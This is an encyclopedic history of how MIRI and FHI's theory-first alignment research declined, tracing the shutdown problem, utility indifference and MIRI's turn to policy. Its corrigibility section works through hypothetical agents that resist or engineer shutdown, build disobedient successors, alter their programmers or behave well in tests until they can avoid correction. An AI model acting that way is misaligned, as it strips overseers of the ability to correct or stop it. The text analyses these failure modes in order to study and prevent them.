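# The decline of theory-first alignment organizations and the changed criteria for solving AI alignment

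## What theory-first groups required of a solution

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, but researchers have never agreed on one definition of alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions. The older theory-first groups had in mind systems smarter than any person, and they required both good behavior and an explanation of why it would continue.

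Two organizations did much to define that higher standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did basic research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, a subject its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about since the early 2000s. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the University of Oxford, studied threats to humanity's long-term future, and some of its staff worked on technical questions about AI. Both were theory-first organizations, meaning they tried to understand agency and goals through mathematics or philosophy before relying on experiments with current models. By the end of 2024, MIRI had ended its agent foundations team, Oxford had closed FHI, and the field's largest funder had come to prefer experiments on existing models.

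Over the same years, the field also changed its success criteria, meaning what must be true before alignment counts as solved or a system as safe enough. The theory-first groups had demanding criteria, which required an explanation or guarantee that should hold for systems smarter than people. According to one account, these criteria faded because their holders lost posts, money and influence, and nobody had shown the criteria to be mistaken. Judging that account requires a fairly exact idea of the criteria. The usual summary, that MIRI wanted a mathematical proof of safety, is wrong.

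### Friendly AI and the matter of proof

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a machine intelligence that is good for people and stays so while it improves itself. The second requirement called for proof because a failure rate that most engineers would accept for a single step compounds over many steps. If an AI rewrites its own code a thousand times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, the probability that the goals survive is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. After ten thousand rewrites, it is below one in twenty thousand.

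A formal proof does not decay in this way. In a 2005 mailing-list message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces, Yudkowsky explained that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not claim certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent, but he valued proof because its errors do not accumulate. In a 2008 post he described programmers with strong insight into intelligence who build a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and wrote that he saw no other way to hit so narrow a target.

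By 2013, enough readers had mistaken this for a demand that somebody prove an AI safe that MIRI wrote to correct them, and reported that its staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly". It used examples from cryptography to argue that a proof would not guarantee safety. Michael Rabin showed in 1979 that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians assume is hard but have not proven. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an adversary could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen text. The proof was sound, but its formal requirements had left out this kind of attack. In another case, researchers published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof, and others broke it two years later because the proof contained an unnoticed error. Similarly, the formal specification of "friendly"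 might omit something people care about, or the proof about an AI design might be wrong. MIRI thought the specification problem was much harder for friendliness than for encryption, since it involves a good deal of philosophy.

However, the same article also contains the sentence: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The common belief therefore has some basis, since in 2013 MIRI treated proof as necessary for something, but a footnote narrows the claim. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AI formally, and suggested that perhaps only a top layer of control would be open to proof. It also guessed that when Yudkowsky spoke of proof, he had meant proofs about the AI's internal structure. Such proofs would raise confidence in the AI's behavior, but they would not prove it safe, because they would demonstrate nothing about what it would do in the physical world.

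A later program, at the British research agency ARIA, gives proof a more central place. Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe to use.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI stated its criterion most carefully in the research agenda it announced on 23 December 2014, originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into reliable design, tolerance of error and the learning of values. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each major problem area. In 2016 MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. The phrase became a name for the whole line of research, which studies how idealized agents reason, decide,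 change themselves and accept correction.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the paper later titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a system aligned if it is smarter than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They write that an implementation that merely seems to meet the challenge of alignment is not enough, and that its builders also need a "solid formal understanding of why that confidence is justified". Testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is insufficient, "even if the testing is extensive".

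The agenda divides formal understanding into two parts. A system's builders must know precisely what problem it is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until somebody has a design for a smarter-than-human system. The agenda is almost entirely about the first, which it treats as open to study in 2014.

Theory-first groups modeled the kind of knowledge they wanted on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess does. Claude Shannon answered this argument in a 1950 paper that described perfect play as a search through a tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large to search completely, but programmers who understand the idea can say what their shortcuts approximate, and so have some grounds for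 trusting them. MIRI wanted the equivalent of Shannon's paper for general intelligence. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2015), made the comparison at length in *MIRI's Approach*. He said explicitly that the idealized algorithms were never meant to run, just as Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, did not compute a full game tree.

MIRI concluded that testing is "essential, but not sufficient", and that a smarter search process would find stranger solutions than those already seen in experiments. The usual example is a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs contained no oscillator in the usual sense. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified signals from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had instead tested their candidates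 on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, they would have left out radio reception, and no number of simulated tests would have shown them how their method could go wrong.

Soares and Fallenstein called the largest group of problems in their agenda "highly reliable agent design." They wanted an architecture that would reliably pursue whatever objectives its makers gave it, good or bad, and they treated choosing good objectives as a separate problem. They picked four topics in this area.

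- **Realistic world-models.** The best mathematical theory of learning from observation, due to Ray Solomonoff, treats the learner as standing outside the world it observes. A real machine is a part of its world and runs on the world's physics. Nobody had a formal statement of the learning problem for a learner in that position. A related puzzle concerns goals. If a machine is to make diamonds, and "diamond" means carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, what happens to the goal when the machine discovers that atoms are not the bottom level of physics?
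- **Decision theory.** To choose an action, an agent must work out what would happen if it acted otherwise. Take a deterministic program that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Neither copy can influence the other, so standard causal reasoning recommends defection to both. Yet the two must do the same thing, and both would do better by cooperating. No existing theory said in general how to reason about a program's doing what it does not in fact do.
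- **Logical uncertainty.** Probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Someone who has the complete blueprint of a complicated ball-dropping machine may still have no idea which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Nearly all real reasoning is like this, and it lacked a satisfactory theory.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent that designs a smarter successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every case, or the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument ("it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound") collides with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a sufficiently strong and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

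The agenda's last topic is a neater version of Yudkowsky's old concern about self-modification, and it is the part that comes closest to asking for proof. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent rewriting itself might need "something akin to formal verification" in critical situations, with looser reasoning everywhere else. They leave out program verification itself, saying that an active community already works on it.

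Two further parts of the agenda deal with how to build systems that let people correct mistakes made in designing them, and how a machine could learn what to value. The agenda includes only problems that people could make progress on now, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. An automated engineer with odd goals may still do honest work on computer vision, but it makes no sense to ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers to design one without that incentive.

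The agenda makes fairly modest claims for itself. It allows that normal AI research might produce the missing theory in time, that trustworthy early systems might take over part of the work, and that the problems might not be fully soluble. It still requires that somebody understand why the system will behave well before anyone relies on it. Critics nevertheless raised many objections, and mainly questioned whether such theory would ever apply to the systems engineers were going to build.

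### The shutdown problem

One of the six supporting papers deals with shutdown, a problem small enough to explain in full. An agent that maximizes a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) normally has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can score more by continuing to run. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010), a report written at FHI, describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This guarantees little, because the AI only has to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing the motive to do so by making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

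In *Corrigibility* (2015), a joint MIRI and FHI paper, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Failure to produce corrigible agents, they write, "seems like sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". They do not count it as success to add penalties for deception to an agent that already has a motive to deceive, because the agent then has a reason to search for forms of deception that the penalties do not cover. They regard a program that runs such a search as dangerous even if the search fails, so they want an agent that never has the motive.

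Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a utility function U_N, a first attempt at their real goals and quite possibly flawed, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. If the programmers press the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
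2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or otherwise to bring a press about.
4. U favors building subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. In all other respects the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 4 from shutting down after a press, with a 50% chance of a press. Its expected utility is 7. If it can jam the button, and doing so lowers its utility by 1, it will, because it then gets 9 for certain. If shutting down instead gives a utility of 16, the agent does better when somebody presses the button, and it might deliberately cause harm to make sure that somebody does.

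Utility indifference balances the two cases with a correction term, θ:

> U = U_N if there is no press
> U = U_S + θ if there is a press
> where θ = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

With the numbers above, θ = 10 − 4 = 6. A press is now worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as no press, so the expected utility is 10 whatever the chance of a press. Jamming the button would lower it to 9. The agent gains nothing from this kind of interference and will avoid it if it reduces expected utility even slightly. If the button is pressed, the agent does shut down, because θ is a constant by then and cannot affect its last choice, so the first desideratum holds. The fifth also holds in a sense, because until it is settled whether the button will be pressed, the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is sure nobody will ever press it.

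That last property also causes the problem. Soares and colleagues keep the balance by setting the term θ separately for each first action the agent might take, and the agent can exploit this.

The proposal completely fails the fourth desideratum, which concerns successors. An agent writing software for heavy machinery could make it obey shutdown commands, which takes slightly more effort and gives an expected U_N of 9.99, or ignore them, which gives 10. If someone presses the shutdown button and the machinery keeps running, U_S is terrible, say −1,000. But θ then adds 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent still gets 10. It therefore chooses the disobedient software to gain 0.01, and would do so no matter how much harm followed a press. The version in Armstrong's later work avoids this problem, but its agent acts as though it held false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

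The other failure is that the agent can have an incentive to control when the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. Now suppose it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and θ raises the agent's expected utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, causing its own shutdown on tails, which violates the third desideratum. If an existing arm would press the button on heads instead, the agent has reason to remove it, which violates the second. This behavior is called "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. By the same reasoning, an agent has an incentive to alter its programmers if they would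 shut it down after a development it rates highly.

The claim that the agent gains nothing by influencing the button is true of simple interference, such as jamming it at some loss to itself, but false once the agent can link a press to how things turn out.

Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open", for reasons that went beyond these failures. They thought a better account of counterfactual reasoning, one of the agenda's own topics, might fix the news-management. They had no such hope for the successor problem, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also makes it careless. The desiderata also seemed to conflict, since it was unclear how much of U_N an agent should give up to keep its machines obedient if it is supposed to maximize U_N "otherwise". Nor could anyone say exactly what U_S should reward. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger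 people by stopping at once, but dismantling the site safely could take days. Soares and colleagues suspected that a real solution might have to abandon utility maximization. LessWrong's reference page on *utility indifference* similarly describes Armstrong's original report as having stated the problem crisply without solving it.

These results follow directly from expected utility maximization, as *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out, and don't depend on exotic assumptions about agents. They are relevant to an AI system to the extent that it can be accurately described as an expected utility maximizer.

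### What a test can establish

An experimenter would instead study the shutdown problem by building an agent, giving it tasks, pressing the button, and observing what it does. Suppose the agent shows no resistance in 300 independent trials. If the true rate of resistance were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds 0.00994. The experimenter can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of resistance is below about 1 percent.

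A run of trials without a failure gives a real bound on an agent's failure rate, and a loose bound takes few trials. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. The larger limitation is that the bound applies only to situations like those in the experiment, however many trials are run. It does not cover an agent that has gained new abilities or can tell a trial from the real thing. An agent would pass the trials if it pursued its programmers' preferred goal only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, a possibility that Soares and colleagues mention and that Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

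The utility-indifferent agent would also pass a behavioral test, since it shuts down on command every time and will not spend a penny to jam the button. Its fault appears only when it can build something like the arm, and an experimenter who had not thought of the arm would have no reason to supply the parts. Three pages of algebra were enough to show the fault without building anything. But the algebra describes an agent that maximizes exactly this function, and an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a trained network is such an agent. MIRI held that builders need both theoretical and experimental evidence, and its agenda concentrated on theory partly because so few people were working on it.

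These two kinds of evidence can be combined in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. In one, the 300 trials could support the claim that a certain model, doing certain work, will stop when told to. The argument would still need a premise that the work resembles the trials, and a stated acceptable failure rate. The criterion in a safety case can be lax or strict. A person who held MIRI's criterion would accept a safety case for a smarter-than-human system only if it explained why good test results should carry over to untested situations.

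### Criterion, method and standing

Utility indifference's own proponents showed that it failed, but the five desiderata still stood, though their authors doubted how to make the last two precise. Utility indifference was a method, meaning a research program meant to meet a criterion, and the desiderata were the criterion. MIRI changed methods more than once without announcing a change of criterion. In 2016, it described its new machine learning agenda, its 2014 agenda and "Concrete problems in AI safety", a well-known 2016 paper by researchers outside MIRI, as different approaches to the same problem. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, introduced a further program, with more software and experiment, as a set of new approaches to the sort of problem MIRI had always worked on. He added that anyone who had not been interested in the earlier theory would probably not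 be interested in the new work either.

The failure of a particular theorem or research program is at most an indirect argument against the criterion itself. But if no method ever comes near to meeting a criterion, it starts to look like a poor guide to action, even if it accurately describes what safety would take. A demanding criterion can also be wrong. Critics could argue against it by showing that good behavior in tests carries over to much more capable systems, for reasons people understand well enough. They could also show that the required guarantee is impossible, or that builders can get safety some other way, such as by having trusted systems check untrusted ones.

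Losing an argument is also different from losing institutional standing, meaning the posts, money, trainees and deference that let a group set the questions others work on. A group can lose standing because a university or donor changes priorities, even if its arguments are as good as before, and it can keep its standing for years after its arguments have failed. The two losses are harder to separate when a funder reads a group's research agenda, judges it unpromising and puts the money elsewhere. The group then loses standing because the funder found its argument unconvincing, but an observer who saw only the money move would miss that reason.

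With these distinctions in hand, the explanation for the change in the field comes apart into three links:

1. The theory-first organizations declined.
2. Their decline removed holders of demanding criteria from positions of influence.
3. The absence of those people, and not any refutation of their views, changed what the field counts as success.

Each link needs its own evidence. The first is the easiest to check because closures and staff departures leave records, but size is a poor measure of decline. In July 2015, when its agenda was new and widely discussed, MIRI had three people on its research team. Its standing in the field never depended on its size, so it could lose that standing even while growing.

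The claim that the decline reduced the researchers' influence fails if they moved to other posts where people still listened to them, or if they had never had much influence on the laboratories that build AI systems. The claim that their absence changed the criteria is the hardest to establish. It requires that the field once held something like the demanding criteria, gave them up only after their advocates left, and would probably have kept them had the advocates stayed. It also requires that the objections to the agenda, some of which funders and machine-learning researchers had put in writing while MIRI was still hiring, were not strong enough to change the criteria on their own.

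## How MIRI withdrew from agent foundations

MIRI withdrew from agent foundations in stages between 2017 and 2024, and the reasons it gave concerned time and research progress. In 2017 its leaders also started a separate project, which MIRI later called a failure. Work on agent foundations continued alongside that project and for more than three years after it ended. Accounts of the withdrawal often confuse the two, making it seem that MIRI tried its mathematical agenda, found that it failed and turned to politics.

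Until 2012, MIRI held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and tried to build communities that took threats to human survival seriously. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back its public outreach in 2013 and turned its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI. That decision led to the 2014 agenda.

### A second program

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, might come sooner than they had believed. Part of their evidence was AlphaGo, a Go program that had gone within a few months from being no match for the weakest human professionals to beating the strongest, without any new conceptual breakthrough by its makers. The change of view was fairly modest, since MIRI still thought there was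 a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But slow research was now less valuable, and an AGI that came early would probably have more in common with existing machine learning.

MIRI's ratings of its own public research show the effect on the original agenda. MIRI rated each area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), based on the largest single result in that area. Soares added forecasts for 2017.

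| Research area | 2015 forecast / result | 2016 forecast / result | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of error | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

The score of 5 was for 2016, when MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Progress on tolerance of error, the area that includes the shutdown problem, twice fell well short of the forecast. Soares expected less progress in 2017 partly because MIRI was putting fewer hours into some of these areas. MIRI's researchers therefore began spending less time on agent foundations after two years in which parts of it had beaten expectations, and before anyone at MIRI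 had called it a failure.

MIRI wanted the time for a new line of work. Its *2017 in Review* (2018) describes a shift toward programming and experiment, with recruitment aimed at engineers. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained the purpose of the new work but withheld the technical details. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce their errors. Soares thought that an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. He wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand from the start. He warned that the team's algorithms were "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon". Members of the team wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to formal logic, and built software to test their intuitions.

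Agent foundations continued alongside the new program, as MIRI (2017) had told its donors it would. At the end of 2018, MIRI listed several recent public results in the area, though it called them relatively small. The two programs addressed the same sort of problem, and while working on the new one, Soares came across a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. This overlap makes it understandable to treat them as one program, but they had different methods and needed different recruits, and MIRI eventually gave separate reasons for dropping each.

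### Private research

In the same 2018 post, Soares announced that MIRI's research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was that a theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to show that nobody could predict whether a given insight from MIRI would do so. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the rounding error can be. It does not make computers faster, and a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the work that led researchers to neural networks that can. MIRI's researchers knew about this risk and avoided whole areas of thought. They reported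 thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private.

Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations. Soares said MIRI was not trying to shift the field of machine learning or exert any other kind of influence, since most people who worried about AGI were already doing that. He expected clear ideas to spread quickly once someone had them. MIRI was betting that it could neglect its influence for some years and then give developers something they would want to use.

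Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, that it would help outsiders less and get less criticism from them, and that donors would have less to judge it by. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and thought most of them would probably occur in full.

Later events largely bear him out. MIRI had already begun to replace public events like its 2015 workshops and 2016 colloquium with internal retreats, which gave outsiders fewer chances to learn how it worked. Soares was putting little time into papers. By the end of 2020, the new program had run for more than three years without a published technical account. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) warned that the work MIRI did publish was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders had almost nothing to read that would help them judge its main effort. Some people at MIRI still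 published and taught. Evan Hubinger, for example, wrote a survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI and mentored two newcomers in 2020. But MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and did not return until 2024.

Soares expected that privacy would speed the research up enough to make up for all this. But Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that highly secretive work had left him somewhat burned out and that the lack of feedback had probably slowed it significantly. He had also never understood how the work was supposed to help anyone. People at MIRI assumed that if they found something good enough, something would happen, but he could not tell what.

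### What failed in 2020

In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's assessment that the program begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether the cause was their own execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress. The field faced an unknown deadline, so a project that moved too slowly had to give way to one with a better chance of success. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments.

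MIRI did not extend this verdict to agent foundations, and in the same statement it named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" drop the usual assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with its environment, and let the boundary depend on how one divides up a situation. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Both address the old question of how a machine can model a world larger than itself.

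MIRI did not lower its standards either. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most outside proposals and predicted that whatever they tried next would not look much like popular research directions elsewhere.

Because the program was private, other people learned very little from its failure. If MIRI had published the work, an outsider might have found the mistake or learned what to avoid. As it was, nobody outside MIRI could tell which of Soares's three explanations was right.

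### Policy above research

Over the next two years MIRI supported both programs on a smaller scale while it looked for something more promising, but it found nothing. In 2023 its leaders decided that the world was more likely to stop building dangerous AI than to learn in time how to make it safe. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, published a strategy with objectives in policy, communications and research. He expected the first two to take priority. The policy goal was an enforced international halt to the development of AI smarter than people.

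Harlan Stewart, who revived the newsletter that year, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had thought likely. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. In December 2023, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but it considered the other plans it knew of even less likely to succeed.

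The strategy appeared with a dissent from a MIRI staff member, who agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought research was what MIRI did best. The dissenter wanted more staff for empirical research, and technical work that could support safety standards. MIRI's experience with agent foundations might supply some of the theory. This work would be aimed at government science advisers and decision-makers at AI laboratories, because the dissenter doubted that regulation would achieve much within one to three years. The dissenter wanted research to remain central but was hardly arguing to keep agent foundations unchanged.

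### The end of the team

MIRI closed its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024. It explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had moved on to other priorities. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would yield significant results in the time available. The team had depended on their confidence in the work, and it had no other backer with enough influence to keep it at MIRI.

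Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, a charity lends a project its legal status and handles its accounts, while the project relies on donations made specifically for it. MIRI reported that it had instead decided on a complete separation. It praised the team for some "stellar work" but did not explain why it had rejected sponsorship.

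The stated reason does not fit easily with the new strategy. If agent foundations lacked only time, a halt would supply it, and an organization campaigning for a halt might be expected to keep the research alive. When readers raised this, a member of MIRI's staff answered that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, and added, as a personal view, that it was good on balance that the work existed. The leaders' judgment, as the staff member described it, is harsher than the one in the newsletter, because it would apply even if there were enough time. MIRI did not publish an argument for it. But Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking only for himself, later called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", and thought that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

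In a post in August 2024, Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and after that on applying for grants and looking for work. He had not yet found funding, and had opened an account on Patreon, where individuals pledge small monthly payments. The first supporters to reply mostly told him to ask for more. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had advised him to continue the same research, and he planned to, with the tiling problem as his main program.

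Demski continued his work. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that he spent part of 2025 working with four mentees, two of whom co-authored a paper on how one intelligence can trust another. Garrabrant and the rest of the team also left to work as independent researchers.

One of their supporters had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the team that a separate organization would be healthier, because the researchers could raise their own money and would not depend on leaders who had lost hope in their work. This led to AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received relatively little, and the researchers went back to applying for grants individually.

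In 2026, AFFINE was the name of a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic, led by Mateusz Bagiński. Thirty fellows came to study the parts of alignment that still lack an agreed framework, and Demski was one of the mentors. The organizers complained that the field's incentives strongly discouraged this kind of open-ended research. They planned a second seminar and asked donors for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. AFFINE's account page shows one donation of $10,000 for this purpose. The seminar trains newcomers, which MIRI had mostly stopped doing in this area, but it cannot offer the long-term salaries that the team lost.

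### The condition for lifting a halt

MIRI did not lower its standard when the team left. In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI called for a halt until humanity's knowledge, and its "justified confidence" that it understood the relevant phenomena, had changed drastically. The halt would also last until people could keep such systems away from malicious or careless actors.

The first condition is close to what Soares and Fallenstein asked for in 2014, when they wanted the builders of a system to understand why their confidence in it was justified. That was a standard for researchers, and the agenda broke it down into problems that somebody might solve. Ten years later, MIRI offered the condition to governments as the point at which they might let development resume. It would bind every laboratory, including those that had never accepted MIRI's view of research. It is also much vaguer, since MIRI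 did not specify how much understanding would be enough or who would judge, and it admitted that regulators might have trouble telling when the threshold had been reached.

Soares suggested that researchers could get around that difficulty by working on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains in software, instead of trying to build AGI from scratch. He thought this would be far less risky and that success would be much easier to recognize. He and Yudkowsky both believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should leave it to smarter successors. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to expect a present-day research team to meet the criterion, whatever method it uses. That makes the closure of the agent foundations team easier to understand, though it does not lower the criterion.

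If governments were not ready to agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build what it called an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

### The book and the work since

Soares and Yudkowsky took the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 *New York Times* bestseller. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques or understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The reference to understanding retains a little of the old criterion, since the book does not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

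MIRI announced a technical governance team in 2024, when the team had only two members. It has studied whether governments could monitor the chips used in AI development and what an international halt would look like. It published a draft treaty alongside the book and later a fuller draft agreement. MIRI also has trainees again, but in governance. In spring 2026 SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with research mentors, listed a MIRI project on how nations that distrust each other might come to rely on an agreement about AI.

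Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications and left early in 2026, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped doing technical alignment research, but that it was now a much smaller part of its work. She added that the research was still necessary because MIRI does not want to halt AI forever and somebody will eventually need a technical solution. She had returned to technical alignment research herself, as an independent researcher.

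### A voluntary choice by a solvent organization

One could object that none of this was a loss of standing, because MIRI chose its course and could afford to do so. Its finances support this objection. The figures below come from MIRI's own budgets and estimates, not its tax filings.

| Year | Annual budget or spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million | Agent foundations |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Start of the second program |
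| 2020 | $7.7 million | Second program, until it failed |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Search for a new strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Policy and communications; agent foundations team closed |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | Book and governance research |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | Policy and communications |

MIRI was short of money in 2016, when it could not be sure of raising its basic target of $750,000. The next year it raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors in a single fundraiser and set out to hire ten new researchers (MIRI, 2017). At the end of 2018, according to *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), it was the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI. That year's fundraiser brought in less, $946,981, which was well past MIRI's first target but short of its second. Still, when MIRI reported the failure of its second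 program in December 2020, it described its funding situation as good (MIRI, 2020). Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had given it $4.38 million that year.

Six months after the agent foundations team left, MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It held no formal fundraisers between 2019 and late 2025. MIRI could have kept paying the team, and there is no sign that a donor forced the decision. Changing course was a financial risk, because MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund advocacy.

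MIRI withdrew from agent foundations by choice, not because outsiders drove it out. Its projected spending for 2024 was more than three times its 2015 budget, but agent foundations had lost its best-known employer. Soares and Yudkowsky, who made the choice, kept their positions and gained a much larger audience, but the withdrawal was not voluntary for Demski and his colleagues, who had to look for money.

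Machine-learning researchers may not have deferred much to MIRI even before it published less. In 2018 Soares complained that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when it got excited about results such as logical induction, and that readers of its papers often badly misunderstood what they were for. He saw little harm in publishing less for these readers. The few outsiders already working on the same problems were the most likely to miss the papers, and he accepted that this was a real drawback.

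The two people who gave up on the team held the demanding criteria as firmly as anyone. They gave up because they thought the work was too slow for the time left, which was an argument against the method and no reason to think that good behavior in tests would be enough. The case therefore fits poorly with the explanation that demanding criteria faded because the people who held them lost their posts. But an outsider who saw the founders of agent foundations give it up could easily conclude that they had given up on the criteria as well, particularly when the only program MIRI had openly called a failure was one whose details nobody outside could inspect.

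## The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The University of Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, more than three years after the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money. FHI's staff did not choose the closure, whereas MIRI's leaders closed their own research team. In its public statements, Oxford did not object to FHI's research on AI, so FHI looks like the best example of a theory-first group that closed for reasons other than its research. It is a much weaker example of how such a closure might change the criteria for solving alignment, because its researchers never shared a single criterion.

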